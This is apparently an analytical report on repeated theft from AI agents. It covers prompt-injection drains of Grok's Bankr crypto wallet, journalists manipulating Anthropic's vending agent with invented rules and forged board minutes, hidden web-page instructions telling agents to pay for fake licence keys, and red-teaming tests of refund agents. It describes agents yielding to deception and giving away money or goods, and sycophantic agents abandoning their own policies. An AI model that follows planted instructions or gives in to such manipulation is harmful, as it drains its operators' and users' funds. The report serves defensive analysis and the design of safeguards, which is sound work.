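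An attacker can't always choose when the attempts happen. If the attack is on a web page, each purchasing agent sees it only when a user's task leads there, so the thefts may be spread over weeks. Sweeps, which send every agent the same message, also work less well against robust agents because the message can't mention each agent's task. An attacker who wants the higher success rate has to adapt the text to one group of similar agents at a time. This may not slow the attacker much, since Hofer and colleagues needed only about 2.4 hours of computing to develop one of their general-purpose texts.

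Even in an instant sweep, one victim's loss is informative about similar agents. Suppose that one template in ten is weak, and that an attack works on 30% of the agents with a weak template and 3% of the rest. Before any theft, an average agent has a 5.7% chance of yielding. If an agent with the same template has just yielded, the chance is

(0.1 × 0.3² + 0.9 × 0.03²) / 0.057 = 17%.

The risk is three times as high for everyone who uses the template. This is a flag effect, meaning that the risk comes from a lasting weakness in the targets, which here is one they share through the template. It is too late to stop the sweep that revealed the weakness, but the next attacker may find it too.

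A repair can prevent more thefts when the attacker moves slowly. In the earlier example, the thief could expect 12 further thefts. If the thief spreads the attempts evenly over 30 days and operators repair every agent after two days, the repairs prevent 11.2 of the 12. If the thief tries every agent within an hour, the repairs come too late to prevent any.

The Knox test alone can't distinguish these cases, because a sweep with one wording would also produce a high ratio. It would succeed mostly on agents with the same template, all on the same day. The time between thefts in each cluster would be more useful, because gaps of days, unlike gaps of seconds, leave time for repairs. No one appears to have published these gaps for thefts from real agents.

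## Crypto wallets: the Grok and Bankr incidents

In the best-documented case of repeat theft from an AI agent, strangers took money from a crypto wallet tied to the chatbot Grok in March 2025 and again in May 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI runs Grok on the social network X, where it replies to people who mention it. Bankr is a separate service whose bot trades and sends cryptocurrency in response to plain-language instructions, including public posts on X.

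Bankr automatically creates a wallet for an X account the first time the account interacts with its bot, and whoever controls the account controls the wallet. Grok's account got a wallet this way. But Grok posts replies to strangers, so anyone who could get it to write a particular sentence could spend the money in its wallet.

### The theft of March 2025

On 7 March 2025 an X user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and Bankr's bot launched it. According to The Block's *Bankrbot ends Grok's unintentional token creation spree by disabling interactions on X* (2025), Grok's wallet didn't hold the 5 million Bankr tokens then required for a launch, so someone in Bankr's community sent them.

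The wallet received a share of the fees whenever people traded DRB. *The Bankr $DRB Surge* (Peaster, 2025) describes how, later the same day, a user manipulated Grok into sending away about 4 ETH of those fees, worth roughly $9,000 at that week's price. Bankr's founder, who goes by "Deployer", then announced that the bot would no longer respond to Grok. The announcement came a little over three hours after Grok's instruction, based on the posting times encoded in the numbers of the X posts that Peaster links to.

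Other accounts don't mention the theft. The Block reports that Bankr blocked Grok because of a run of 17 token launches, and quotes the founder as saying Grok was "not built to responsibly manage its own wallet". The OECD entry *Grok AI Breaks Free, Creates Crypto Tokens, Bankrbot Disables Interactions* classes the episode as a hazard, meaning that harm was possible but had not happened. This is weak evidence against a theft, because the entry's summary is AI-generated and puts the wallet on Solana, a different blockchain from the one Bankr used.

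One aggregator puts the March 2025 loss much higher, at $330,000. 4 ETH would have been worth that much only if the price had been nearly forty times higher. The aggregator may have mistaken the wallet's fee income for a loss. ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that the fees soon passed $200,000 and then $500,000, so they stood at $330,000 at some point that week.

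The block stopped Grok from spending money, but its wallet continued to receive fees. Peaster puts the fees received in the week after the theft at more than $600,000. A thief using the old method now had almost no chance of success, but the money available had grown from thousands of dollars to hundreds of thousands. If the block ever failed, a thief would have far more reason to try than in March.

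### The theft of May 2026

The block failed on 4 May 2026, when Bankr's bot sent 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet to a stranger. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* reconstructs the theft from other people's posts, because the thief's own message is gone. In its account, someone posted text in Morse code, Grok decoded it and published the result as a plain instruction to Bankr's bot, and the bot carried it out.

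Estimates of the stolen tokens' value range from $155,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* puts it at about $174,000 at the time of the transfer and reports that the thief quickly moved the tokens to a second wallet and sold them.

Bankr's founder said an earlier version of the agent had a hard-coded rule to ignore Grok, and that the developers did not carry it over when they rewrote the agent. A regression test, which repeats old attacks after every change, would probably have caught the omission. Bankr has since added a stronger block.

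None of these accounts gives the date of the rewrite, which would help explain the theft. If the wallet had been open for a year, nobody had been checking it closely, but if it had been open for only two days, somebody may have been trying the old route regularly, which would be good evidence for boost.

About 80% of the money was returned. CryptoSlate mentions reports that the thief was keeping the rest as an informal bug bounty, the reward a company pays to someone who reports a flaw. According to BeInCrypto, a group called the DRB Task Force rejected that description, calling it outright theft and saying the thief offered to return the 80% only after the community had obtained his personal details.

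If the group is right, the thief returned the money because of the threat of exposure, and a thief who had hidden their identity better would have kept all of it. Even the disputed 20% is worth $31,000 to $40,000, at least three times the total amount stolen in the March 2025 theft.

### How the wallet gained the right to send

BeInCrypto reports that the thief first gave Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership, a token that unlocked the agent's full transfer abilities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* also mentions the gift but qualifies it with "reportedly". CryptoSlate reports that the thief identified a membership token in the wallet before the attack, and that the token was only one part of a wider set of permissions. Bankr's founder blamed the theft on the missing block.

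In the earlier theft, Grok's wallet sent 4 ETH on 7 March 2025. A week later, Peaster wrote that Bankr was still preparing to launch the club, so a wallet did not need a membership to send money then. Bankr may have added the requirement later, or the membership may have unlocked something narrower than the news reports suggest.

If the gift did matter, outsiders twice gave this wallet new powers, first by sending it the tokens needed for a launch and then by sending it the membership. Anyone can send a token to a public wallet address without the owner's consent, so when a service grants rights to whoever holds a token, an attacker can give those rights to a victim's wallet.

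### The fourteen wallets

On 19 May 2026, fifteen days after the DRB theft, Bankr halted transactions because users reported compromised wallets. BeInCrypto's *Bankr Joins May Hack Wave With 14-Wallets Breached* (2026) reports that the company found an attacker had accessed 14 wallets, and that it promised to repay the owners in full. *Bankr Halts Trading After 14 Wallets Lose $150K To AI Attack* puts the total loss at roughly $150,000, an average of nearly $11,000 per wallet.

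Security specialists disagreed about the cause. The founder of SlowMist, a blockchain security company, blamed the same link between Grok and Bankr. The head of security at Halborn, another blockchain security company, thought the cause might be a failure in how Bankr stored or protected the wallets' keys.

SlowMist's explanation is incomplete. Bankr says a post from an X account controls only the wallet tied to that account, so a post by Grok should have moved only Grok's money. To reach 14 wallets, the attacker would also have needed the bot to accept Grok's instructions about other people's funds, even after Bankr had installed its stronger block.

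Bankr's advice to the victims is more consistent with stolen keys. It told them to scan their devices for malware and create new seed phrases (the lists of words from which a wallet's keys can be rebuilt). But Bankr was still investigating and also told them to cancel any open spending permissions, so it may have been covering every possibility.

The auditing company QuillAudits appears to support the key explanation. Its *The Quill Sentinel* (2026) lists Bankr, with a loss of $170,000, among the firms that lost funds to compromised keys in May. But that amount is close to the $174,000 taken on 4 May, when nobody stole a key. The OECD entry *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* attributes the 4 May theft to how the AI interpreted a user's text. QuillAudits may have listed the earlier theft under the wrong cause, in which case its list is not evidence about the later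 one.

A key failure looks somewhat more likely on this evidence. Bankr doesn't appear to have published a final report that would settle the matter.

### Which of the losses were repeats

The classification of the 19 May losses depends on which explanation is right.

| Event | If the link with Grok caused the 19 May losses | If a key failure caused them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March 2025: about 4 ETH from Grok's wallet | First offence | First offence |
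| March 2025: 17 token launches | No theft | No theft |
| 4 May 2026: 3 billion DRB from Grok's wallet | Repeat | Repeat |
| 19 May 2026: 14 wallets | Near repeat | Unrelated in method |

The 4 May theft came 423 days after the first, so it counts as a repeat only if the period examined is longer than a year. The gap can't be compared with the few weeks that typically separate repeat burglaries, because the block kept thieves out for an unknown part of it. The case is more like that of the lending service that reopened a flawed pool a year after a theft.

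The target was arguably the same, even though Bankr had rewritten its agent. The wallet had not changed, and neither had the weakness: one bot treated another bot's public posts as orders.

This weakness existed before anyone exploited it, so the flag explanation, in which a target's lasting traits invite repeated attacks, accounts for at least part of the series. The boost explanation, in which one attack makes later ones more likely, is also plausible, because Grok's March 2025 instruction was a public post and the May 2026 thief could have read it or read about it.

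But people had spent that March openly getting Grok to launch tokens through Bankr. Everyone who watched those launches learned that Grok could give Bankr orders, and would have learned it even if nobody had stolen anything. With only two thefts, and no evidence that the same person committed both, we can't tell how much the first contributed to the second.

Even if a key failure caused the 19 May losses, the earlier theft could still have contributed to them. News of the DRB theft may have drawn a different kind of thief to Bankr, who then looked for another way in. That would still be a boost effect, in which one theft makes another more likely. If we count services instead of wallets, Bankr suffered two incidents in 15 days under either explanation.

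The trail from a trading-bot theft in October 2026 led to a former customer. Someone who has used a service honestly may already know its commands and limits, which is much of what other thieves learn from a first success. An operator who sees such a thief go straight to the right command might wrongly assume that the same person had stolen before without anyone noticing.

### Controls outside the model

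After the DRB theft, Bankr pointed users to optional controls. Users can restrict an API key, the password that lets a program use their account, to certain internet addresses or actions. They can also stop Bankr from executing commands from replies on X. CryptoSlate also found a read-only mode and recipient lists in Bankr's documentation.

The switch for X replies or a recipient list would have stopped the 4 May transfer. A restriction on internet addresses probably would not have, because the instruction arrived through X. These controls are optional, and Bankr's founder said Grok's wallet had no administrator at xAI, so there was apparently nobody to turn them on.

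A list of approved recipients is especially useful against repeat theft because it works the same way whatever the model has read. A thief who finds a new wording, or reuses one that worked, still can't send the money to an address that is not on the list. CryptoSlate recommends that ordinary code outside the model check the recipient, token, amount and timing of every transfer, and that anything outside the rules go to a human.

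Ghosh (2026), in *Proof-Gated Signing*, compared several checks of this kind on a simulated blockchain. The simplest is a fixed list of approved contracts and recipients. A simulation instead runs the transaction on a copy of the blockchain to see what the wallet would lose. Ghosh's own guard starts with such a simulation and then applies two rules to the result:

L ≤ s × V + f

spent + L ≤ W.

V is the value leaving the wallet, excluding payments to approved recipients. L is the part of V for which the wallet gets nothing back, and "spent" is the total of L so far in the session. In the tests, s was 3%, f was $25 and the session budget W was $5,000.

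If an agent swaps $10,000 of one token for $9,850 of another, L is $150. The first rule allows up to $325, so the swap passes. If the agent sends $10,000 to a stranger, L is $10,000 and the guard blocks the transfer. Prices are uncertain, so a program called a solver checks whether any prices within 0.5% of the current ones would break a rule.

A transaction can pass this check and still do harm, because the blockchain may change before the transaction runs. An attacker who controls a contract can make it behave honestly during the simulation and then replace its code. Ghosh's guard therefore writes minimum results into the transaction itself, such as how much of a token the wallet must receive. If the real result falls short, the wallet cancels the whole transaction.

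The tests covered 140 harmful scenarios and 120 honest ones.

| Check | Harmful scenarios prevented | Honest scenarios allowed | Attackers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | $12.18 million |
| Fixed list | 71.4% | 83.3% | $558,000 |
| Simulation and rules | 57.9% | 97.5% | $855,000 |
| Simulation, rules and minimum results | 93.6% | 97.5% | $42,000 |

In 50 of the harmful scenarios, the attacker changed something after the check. Simulation with rules alone missed all 50. With the full guard, the attacker gained nothing in any of them.

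Ghosh also had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, review the transactions in about half of the scenarios. It stopped 58.3% of the harmful ones. Ten of the harmful transactions paid an attacker directly, as in the Grok thefts. The fixed list stopped all ten, and the model stopped six. Showing the model a simulation made it worse at spotting a contract that the attacker would later replace. It approved two of five such attacks without the simulation and all five with it, because the simulation showed no problem.

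Ghosh designed both the guard and the scenarios, so the percentages are weak evidence of how many real thefts the guard would stop. They are better evidence of which kinds of theft each check can catch. None of the checks would detect a gift like the Bankr Club membership, because they examine only what the wallet signs, not what it receives. An operator would need a separate rule that no incoming token can widen an agent's permissions.

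### Spending limits and thieves who return

The full guard failed only in slow-drain scenarios. A misled agent made 20 to 30 swaps through the attacker's trading pool and lost about 1.8% on each, within the 3% that the first rule allows. The session budget eventually stopped the swaps. Attackers took $4,530 to $4,760, compared with $5,700 to $10,800 without a guard.

A $5,000 limit would have cut the loss from Grok's wallet on 4 May by 97%, from $174,000 to $5,000. But Ghosh's budget resets with each session, so a thief who can repeat the drain in 30 sessions could take up to $150,000, almost as much as the DRB thief took at once.

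CryptoSlate recommends per-session limits that reset often, but after each reset a returning thief can steal up to the limit again. As with small refunds, the operator also needs a limit on total unexplained losses, for example $10,000 a month.

Tighter limits also block honest transactions, because ordinary trading fees use up the same budget. Ghosh ran five sessions of 40 honest transactions each. The budget limit blocked nine of the 200, in three of the five sessions, after 23 to 31 transactions. Ghosh suggests letting the budget grow with the volume of trade. This would help honest users, but a thief who can make an agent trade more might also be able to raise its limit.

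### Twenty episodes with real models

Most of Ghosh's scenarios were scripts that assumed the agent had already given in to the attack. To see how often models give in, Ghosh also gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a smaller Claude Haiku model, control of a test wallet. Each model did ten tasks once, and six of the tasks contained a prompt injection, so 12 of the 20 episodes included an attack.

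| Planted attack | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| False invoice | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Fake trading pool | Ignored it | Ignored it |
| Invented fee | Did not pay it | Declined the whole task |
| Fake token giveaway | Declined | Tried to comply |
| Request to transfer ownership | Declined | Tried to comply |
| Fake bridge | Proposed the payment | Proposed the payment |

Eight of the 12 attacks failed because the model did not comply. Haiku tried to comply with two others, but a safety filter in the software running the agents blocked it. Ghosh's only evidence for this is the model's own report. The remaining two attacks reached the guard, which blocked both payments, as the fixed list would have done.

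These are small numbers, and Ghosh had told the models they were on a research testbed, which may have made them more careful. Each model also faced each attack only once. A real thief could try again with different text after a refusal, and success rates in other tests rose considerably over repeated attempts.

The fake bridge is the most worrying of the six. A bridge moves cryptocurrency from one blockchain to another, so even with a real one, the wallet sends a payment and at first receives nothing in return. The planted text described the fake bridge in what looked like ordinary documentation, and both models treated it as real. A thief with such a bridge would have good reason to use it again on the same agent or on others.

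The guard refused the payment because of the money that would have been lost. It did not detect the fraud, so it would also refuse a genuine bridge. An operator who needs bridges must keep a list of approved ones, and the protection then depends on how accurate that list is.

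## Purchasing and customer service agents

People who get money out of a shop's agent usually take a few dollars at a time, and much of what they do looks like ordinary haggling, so a shop can lose money to the same weakness hundreds of times before anybody thinks of it as theft. A thief who empties a crypto wallet, by contrast, takes one large sum in a transfer that anyone can see on the blockchain.

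### The office shop

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, staff talked Claudius into giving out numerous discount codes, and many other people then used those discounts to lower their own prices. It also gave away some items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube.

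One customer's success made it easier for the next to succeed, which is a boost. But Anthropic suspects that the agent was too accommodating from the start because it had been trained to be a helpful assistant, which would be a flag. The problem wasn't limited to one office. *Safety Report August 2025* (Andon Labs, 2025) counts seven machines run by AI agents at various companies, and lists "extreme sycophancy" among the misbehaviour Andon Labs found in them.

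An employee asked Claudius why it offered Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a good point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Anthropic names learning and memory as major difficulties in this phase. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports a similar failure a year later, when Luna, an agent that runs a San Francisco store for Andon Labs, forgot a staff policy it had written itself. An agent's promise to stop giving discounts is unlikely to last unless somebody puts it into the agent's instructions or tools.

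For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius a customer database and let it see what each item had cost. It also added a second agent, "Seymour Cash", as chief executive. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts then fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour rejected over a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots.

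Anthropic doesn't give the original number of discounts or refunds, so we can't tell whether the total value of concessions fell. Suppose the shop had been giving 100 discounts of $2 and 10 refunds of $12 a month, for a total of $320. After these changes it would give 20 discounts and 30 refunds, for a total of $400. An operator who counted only discounts would see an 80% drop and miss the $80 increase in total concessions.

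The shop's profits improved. Anthropic attributes much of this to fixed procedures, such as making Claudius check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and says better instructions reduced the unwise discounts. However, several things changed at once, including the customers' behavior. They grew tired of asking for deals and moved on to other tricks. Some tried to buy gold bars below the market price. Another convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole department had voted for a colleague's suggestion for the chief executive's name. Claudius ended up announcing that the colleague was the new chief executive.

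### The newsroom trial

Anthropic next let outsiders test Claudius in a three-week trial at the *Wall Street Journal* that began in November 2025. Joanna Stern described the trial in an article carried by To Vima. The first version ran on the old Sonnet 3.7 model and followed its rules while only a few colleagues could talk to it. After nearly 70 journalists joined, Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, used more than 140 messages to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it declared a free-for-all meant to last one day. Her colleague Rob Barry then cited a fake company rule and told it to stop charging, so it cut every price to zero. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt, partly because it had bought a PlayStation 5 to give away.

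After a week, Anthropic switched to the newer model and brought in a second agent, Seymour. For a while Claudius refused to cut prices. Long then returned with a forged company document and invented board minutes stating that the board had suspended Seymour's powers and all for-profit sales. Both agents accepted this, and everything was free again.

This is a clear case of repeat victimisation, since the same person targeted the same shop twice in less than three weeks. Long didn't reuse her earlier wording. If she carried anything over, it was probably the knowledge that an elaborate enough story would work, which was still useful after the model was replaced.

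Anthropic and Andon Labs offered another possible explanation, that the agent lost track of its goals as the conversation history grew. If so, each long argument could make an agent easier to manipulate, even for a stranger who knew nothing about the earlier arguments. In that case, clearing the history would help more than blocking Long.

The vending machine agent could spend at most $80 on a single purchase, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*. It bought a PlayStation, which costs several times that, so either somebody approved the purchase or the limit failed. A purchase limit doesn't stop an agent from setting its own prices to zero, so a shop also needs a minimum price that the agent can't change.

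The trial is weak evidence of how often real customers would attack an agent, because Anthropic had invited the journalists to attack this one and they risked nothing. Anthropic also said this version of the model had fewer safeguards than the public version. The trial is better evidence of how long a repair lasts against someone determined to attack again.

Public records of AI incidents don't show this kind of repetition. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for the newsroom trial, under the report *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), although the journalists won free goods at least three times. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) combines the office and newsroom trials into one incident. Anyone who used these databases to calculate a repeat rate would find no repeats in these trials.

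### Tests of refund and booking rules

Violations are easier to count in tests with written policies. In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025), language models played airline customers who wanted something the rules forbade, such as cancelling a ticket that didn't qualify. They attempted each of 20 such tasks four times. The table gives results with GPT-4o as both agent and customer.

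| Customer's approach | Success on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Asks without any strategy | 42.5% |
| Keeps repeating the request | 47.5% |
| Appeals to emotion | 50.0% |
| Plans lies around the airline's policy | 70.0% |

With planned lies, an attempt that followed a success on the same task succeeded an estimated 87% of the time, compared with 31% after a failure. These estimates come from the published figures. A single attempt succeeded 70.0% of the time, and at least one of two attempts succeeded 79.2% of the time. Both attempts therefore succeeded 70.0 + 70.0 − 79.2 = 60.8% of the time, which is 87% of the 70.0% success rate for a single attempt.

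The simulated customers learned nothing from one attempt to the next, so this difference is purely a flag effect, meaning that some rules were harder for the agent to enforce. A real customer who got a forbidden cancellation would have good reason to try the same thing on the next booking.

GPT-4o did much better in a simulated shop, where it had to follow a simple rule to verify customers' identity before acting. Planned lies got past that rule 2.5% of the time, and plain requests never did. In the airline tests, reminding the agent of the relevant rules before each reply helped at first. But even with the best reminder, the lies had worked on more than 80% of the tasks by the fourth attempt, averaged over five models. The simulated liars could read the airline's whole policy, which real liars can do only if it is public.

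Newer models also have trouble. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models as a shop's support agent against a simulated customer who didn't know the policy, adapted to each reply and kept going after a refusal. The failure rate ranged from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral Large 3. When the same simulated customer had no prepared story or tactics, the rate for Opus 4.8 was 12%.

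An agent can fail this test without losing the shop any money. After the attack, the customer usually asks for something the policy allows, such as a refund to a gift card already on the account. An agent that resists the attack but then refuses this request, perhaps because it has become suspicious, also fails. The share of agents that gave in to the attack is therefore probably lower than the failure rate.

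The failure rate rose by 17 percentage points on average, to between 42% and 66%, when the customer started with an unrelated honest request. Longer conversations alone don't seem to explain this, because splitting the attack into more messages had much less effect, and showing two of the models the policy again before the attack didn't help. Both requests were in the same conversation, so the test didn't measure whether an agent that remembers last month's honest purchases would also be easier to deceive. If so, a thief could build up a good record cheaply.

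Two defences reduced failures by only 8 and 9 points on average. One uses ordinary code to check each action against the shop's database, much like the guards for crypto wallets. This check can miss a lie about something that isn't in the database.

### Where bargaining ends

An operator can't treat every request for an exception as an attack. A customer at Luna's store asked for a discount on some books because he might make a YouTube video about his visit, and Luna let him take a sweatshirt worth about $70, according to *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* (NBC News Clone, an unofficial copy of an NBC News report). When a reporter asked for a similar favour while buying a candle, Luna refused. A human manager could have agreed to the first deal too, and there is no sign that the customer lied.

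Deception is a better sign of an attacker than persistence. In the airline tests, repeating the request raised the success rate by only 5 points, compared with 27.5 points for planned lies. A customer who asks ten times and tells the truth is bargaining, even if the agent gives more than its owner wanted. Someone who invents a rule, forges a document or plants instructions for the agent to obey is attacking it. By this standard, Barry and Long were both attackers, though without hostile intent.

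Two early chatbot cases illustrate the difference between honest reliance and deliberate manipulation. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had honestly relied on its chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares. A few months earlier, a man had told a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, then got it to agree to sell him a car for $1, but the dealer did not hand over the car.

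The hardest case to classify is a customer who discovers that an agent pays refunds it shouldn't and keeps asking for them. If the customer falsely says a parcel never came, they have committed fraud. If they truthfully describe a purchase that the policy excludes and the agent pays anyway, the mistake is mainly the shop's. The shop should count a $40 refund as a loss in either case, but only the false claim belongs in a count of repeat victimisation.

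### One refund in fifty

Suppose 5,000 people a month ask a shop's agent for a $40 refund they aren't entitled to, and it wrongly pays 1 in 50. That is 100 wrongful refunds, or $4,000, an average of 80 cents per request. Suppose also that the successful customers were merely lucky and that customers don't share what they know. If all 100 asked again the next month, about two would succeed.

Then one of them posts a request that works half the time. Of the usual 5,000 people, 500 copy it and get 250 refunds, while the other 4,500 still succeed 2% of the time and get 90. The post also attracts 1,000 people who would never have asked, and 500 of them succeed. The shop now pays 840 wrongful refunds, or $33,600. A copied request yields $20 on average. If 100 of the people who succeeded with it tried again, about 50 would get another refund.

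Most customers who receive a wrongful refund will never post about it, but a few posts can cause many more refunds. The post caused 740 extra refunds. If one wrongful refund in 1,000 leads to a similar post, the follow-on rate is 0.74. At one in 500, the rate would be 1.48, and losses would keep growing until the posts stopped reaching new readers or the shop fixed the agent.

The shop might not notice quickly. If it also pays 20,000 proper refunds a month, the total rises from 20,100 to 20,840, an increase of less than 4% that a busy sale could also cause. Someone would have to check a sample of refunds to see that wrongful ones had increased more than eightfold.

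It is unclear how often real customers share such requests. Scott (2025) writes in *Rethinking online fraud through criminology, from opportunity to repeat victimization* that people who abuse refunds return to shops where they succeeded and tell others on social media. This is plausible, but Scott gives no figures and works for a company that sells fraud prevention.

### Pages that ask agents to pay

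A purchasing agent can lose small sums repeatedly without anyone talking to it. In July 2026 the security company Zscaler described a website posing as software documentation. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the site contained instructions, hidden from human readers, for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error. The key was worthless, and the payment went to the attackers' crypto wallet. The attackers also manipulated search results to make agents more likely to find the page.

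Zscaler tested the site on its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them paid. The share of real agents that would pay may differ from 15%, because a few models account for most agent use. A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking crypto holdings. Two models judged it legitimate when they saw it alone, but none did when Zscaler also gave them the real site.

The owner of a page that sells worthless keys doesn't need to remember past victims, because search results keep sending agents there. An agent that doesn't remember its first payment is as likely to pay on its second visit, and it has a reason to return because the key didn't fix the error. Few agent owners will investigate a missing $3.

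Some new payment systems make unexpected demands for payment look normal. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes x402, a protocol in which a website responds to an agent's request with a price, and the agent pays and resends the request without human approval. An agent that uses x402 all day can't treat an unexpected bill as a warning sign.

Mao and colleagues sort the threats to agents in commerce into five groups: the integrity of the agent, the authorisation of payments, trust between agents, market manipulation and legal compliance. They also identify 12 ways in which a failure in one part of the system can cause harm in another, some of which they consider speculative. The false licence key starts as a problem of integrity, because the agent relies on a web page, and becomes one of authorisation when money leaves the wallet.

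They also rank agents by how much humans supervise them. At one level, people approve unusual transactions, and at the next they only review the agent's work occasionally. A $3 payment could easily escape review at both. Escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the buyer has received the goods, would help if that party checked that the key worked. But Mao and colleagues cite an unaudited figure of over $3 million in payments between agents on one platform without any escrow.

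### Agents that bargain with agents

An agent can also lose money repeatedly to a counterparty that breaks no rules. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees over a week, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic also ran three simulated versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly gave some people the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5.

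Opus agents sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku agents did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People didn't notice the disadvantage. They rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is perfectly fair.

An agent that overpays by $2.45 on each of 200 purchases a year costs its owner $490, about as much as 12 wrongful refunds of $40 each. This is bargaining, not deception, but a seller who could recognise weak agents would have the same reason as a thief to seek them out again. Anthropic's market was too short and friendly to show whether sellers would learn to do this.

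## What to log so that a return can be recognised

To recognise a repeat theft, an operator needs to know whether each loss involved the same target, attacker and method as the last one, and how long ago that was. A payment record holds little more than an amount, a date and an account, which isn't enough to establish most of this. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design AI agents to record their own activity in detail, which human agents don't do. For example, a shop can store every word its refund agent read before paying.

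### One loss, field by field

Suppose a shop's refund agent pays a customer $45 on 3 March for a parcel the customer says never came. On 24 March the courier confirms the delivery, and the shop blocks the customer's account. On 9 April the agent pays another false claim. The shop's record of the April theft might look like this.

| Field | Entry | What it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment | Refund agent no. 2 | Same target? |
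| Model, instruction and tool versions | Same model and tools as in March, newer instructions | Same target? Same method? |
| Source of the decisive text | Customer's third message (full text stored) | Same method? |
| Action and value | $45 refund, just under the $50 approval limit | Same method? |
| Counterparty | Shop account opened on 7 April | Same attacker? |
| Account or address paid | Same bank card as in March | Same attacker? |
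| Failed attempts | One refused claim for $120 on 8 April | Same attacker? How often do attempts succeed? |
| Time of yield | 9 April, 14:10 | How long since the last theft? |
| Time of discovery | 14 April | How long did the thief have before any repair? |
| Fix applied | March: account blocked. April: agent must check courier records | Has the target changed? |

The card connects the two claims, but they came from different shop accounts, so a log that identified customers only by account would show them as unrelated. The thefts were 37 days apart, but the shop discovered them 21 days apart, so an operator who dates thefts by discovery would underestimate the interval by 16 days.

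If the decisive text came from the agent's memory, the operator also needs the date the agent stored it. An attacker may plant a false entry in January that redirects a payment in April. Without the January date, the operator would search the wrong conversations for the attacker.

### Recognising the target

A log can easily miss a repeat if the same target is recorded in two ways. In police records, for example, if one clerk types "23 Washington Place" and another shortens the street name, a computer may count one house as two. Farrell, Sousa and Weisel avoided this in *The Time-Window Effect in the Measurement of Repeat Victimization* by choosing three American cities whose systems checked each address against a list of streets. McCullagh matched burglaries by map coordinates instead.

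An operator creates the same problem by naming an agent after its version. When "refunds-v12" becomes "refunds-v13", the agent appears in the log as a new target with no history. The deployment should have a permanent number, with the versions in separate fields.

*IDs for AI Systems* (2024) proposes IDs that could link to incidents involving one running copy of an AI system or the whole system, such as all versions of GPT-4. It compares them to an aircraft's tail number, which can lead an inspector to maintenance records for the aircraft's parts. An operator with both kinds of link can count repeats against one deployment and near repeats against others that share its model.

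A number can also cover too many agents. A company that runs refund agents for twelve shops under one number would count thefts from two different shops as a repeat.

### Recognising the attacker

A thief can open a new shop account or switch internet connections in minutes. The destination of the money is probably the best clue that a thief has returned, because the thief needs an account, card or wallet they can use. The operator should still record several clues, since each can fail.

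Customers increasingly send their own agents, which makes identification harder. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes an ID for each running agent, partly because an internet address may not reliably show which agent caused an incident. But a thief could steal an ID, or send 200 copies of one agent, which would look like 200 customers. *IDs for AI Systems* suggests linking each copy's ID to the agent that created it.

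*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) suggests that such an identifier could accompany only important actions, such as purchases, and be visible to the merchant, the bank or both. It could also carry an "agent card" that names the agent's user and developer and lists previous incidents. A merchant could then refuse agents without an acceptable card.

This would work best against thieves who use agents from large companies. Chan and colleagues recognise that someone can avoid detection by downloading a model and running it without involving those companies. A shop that refuses every unidentified agent would also turn away some honest customers.

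The log should allow "unknown" as an answer to whether a thief is new or returning. An operator who records every unidentified thief as new would always get the lowest possible figure for returning thieves. Everson and Pease would likewise have got the lowest figure if they had assumed that their known offenders committed none of the unsolved offences.

### Recognising the method

To compare attack methods, the operator needs the text of the attacks and enough information about the agent to see why each one worked. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools as useful evidence. The activity log should include all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, including the model's written reasoning.

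EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, illustrates the need for detailed logs. It let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. It is unclear from the public accounts whether Copilot mistook the instructions for its user's request or recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. Investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's reasoning to find out, and even then the written reasoning may not match what the model did.

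The difference also matters for a refund agent. A check of courier records would help if the agent believed a false story, but it might not help if the agent recognised the lie and paid anyway, unless ordinary code enforces the result.

Ezell and colleagues also want incident reports to give the exact model and system version, and settings such as the random seed, a number that helps reproduce a model's random choices. An operator needs these to rebuild the agent as it was and try the attack again. For tools, they recommend recording what changed, such as the contents of a shopping cart before, during and after the agent used it.

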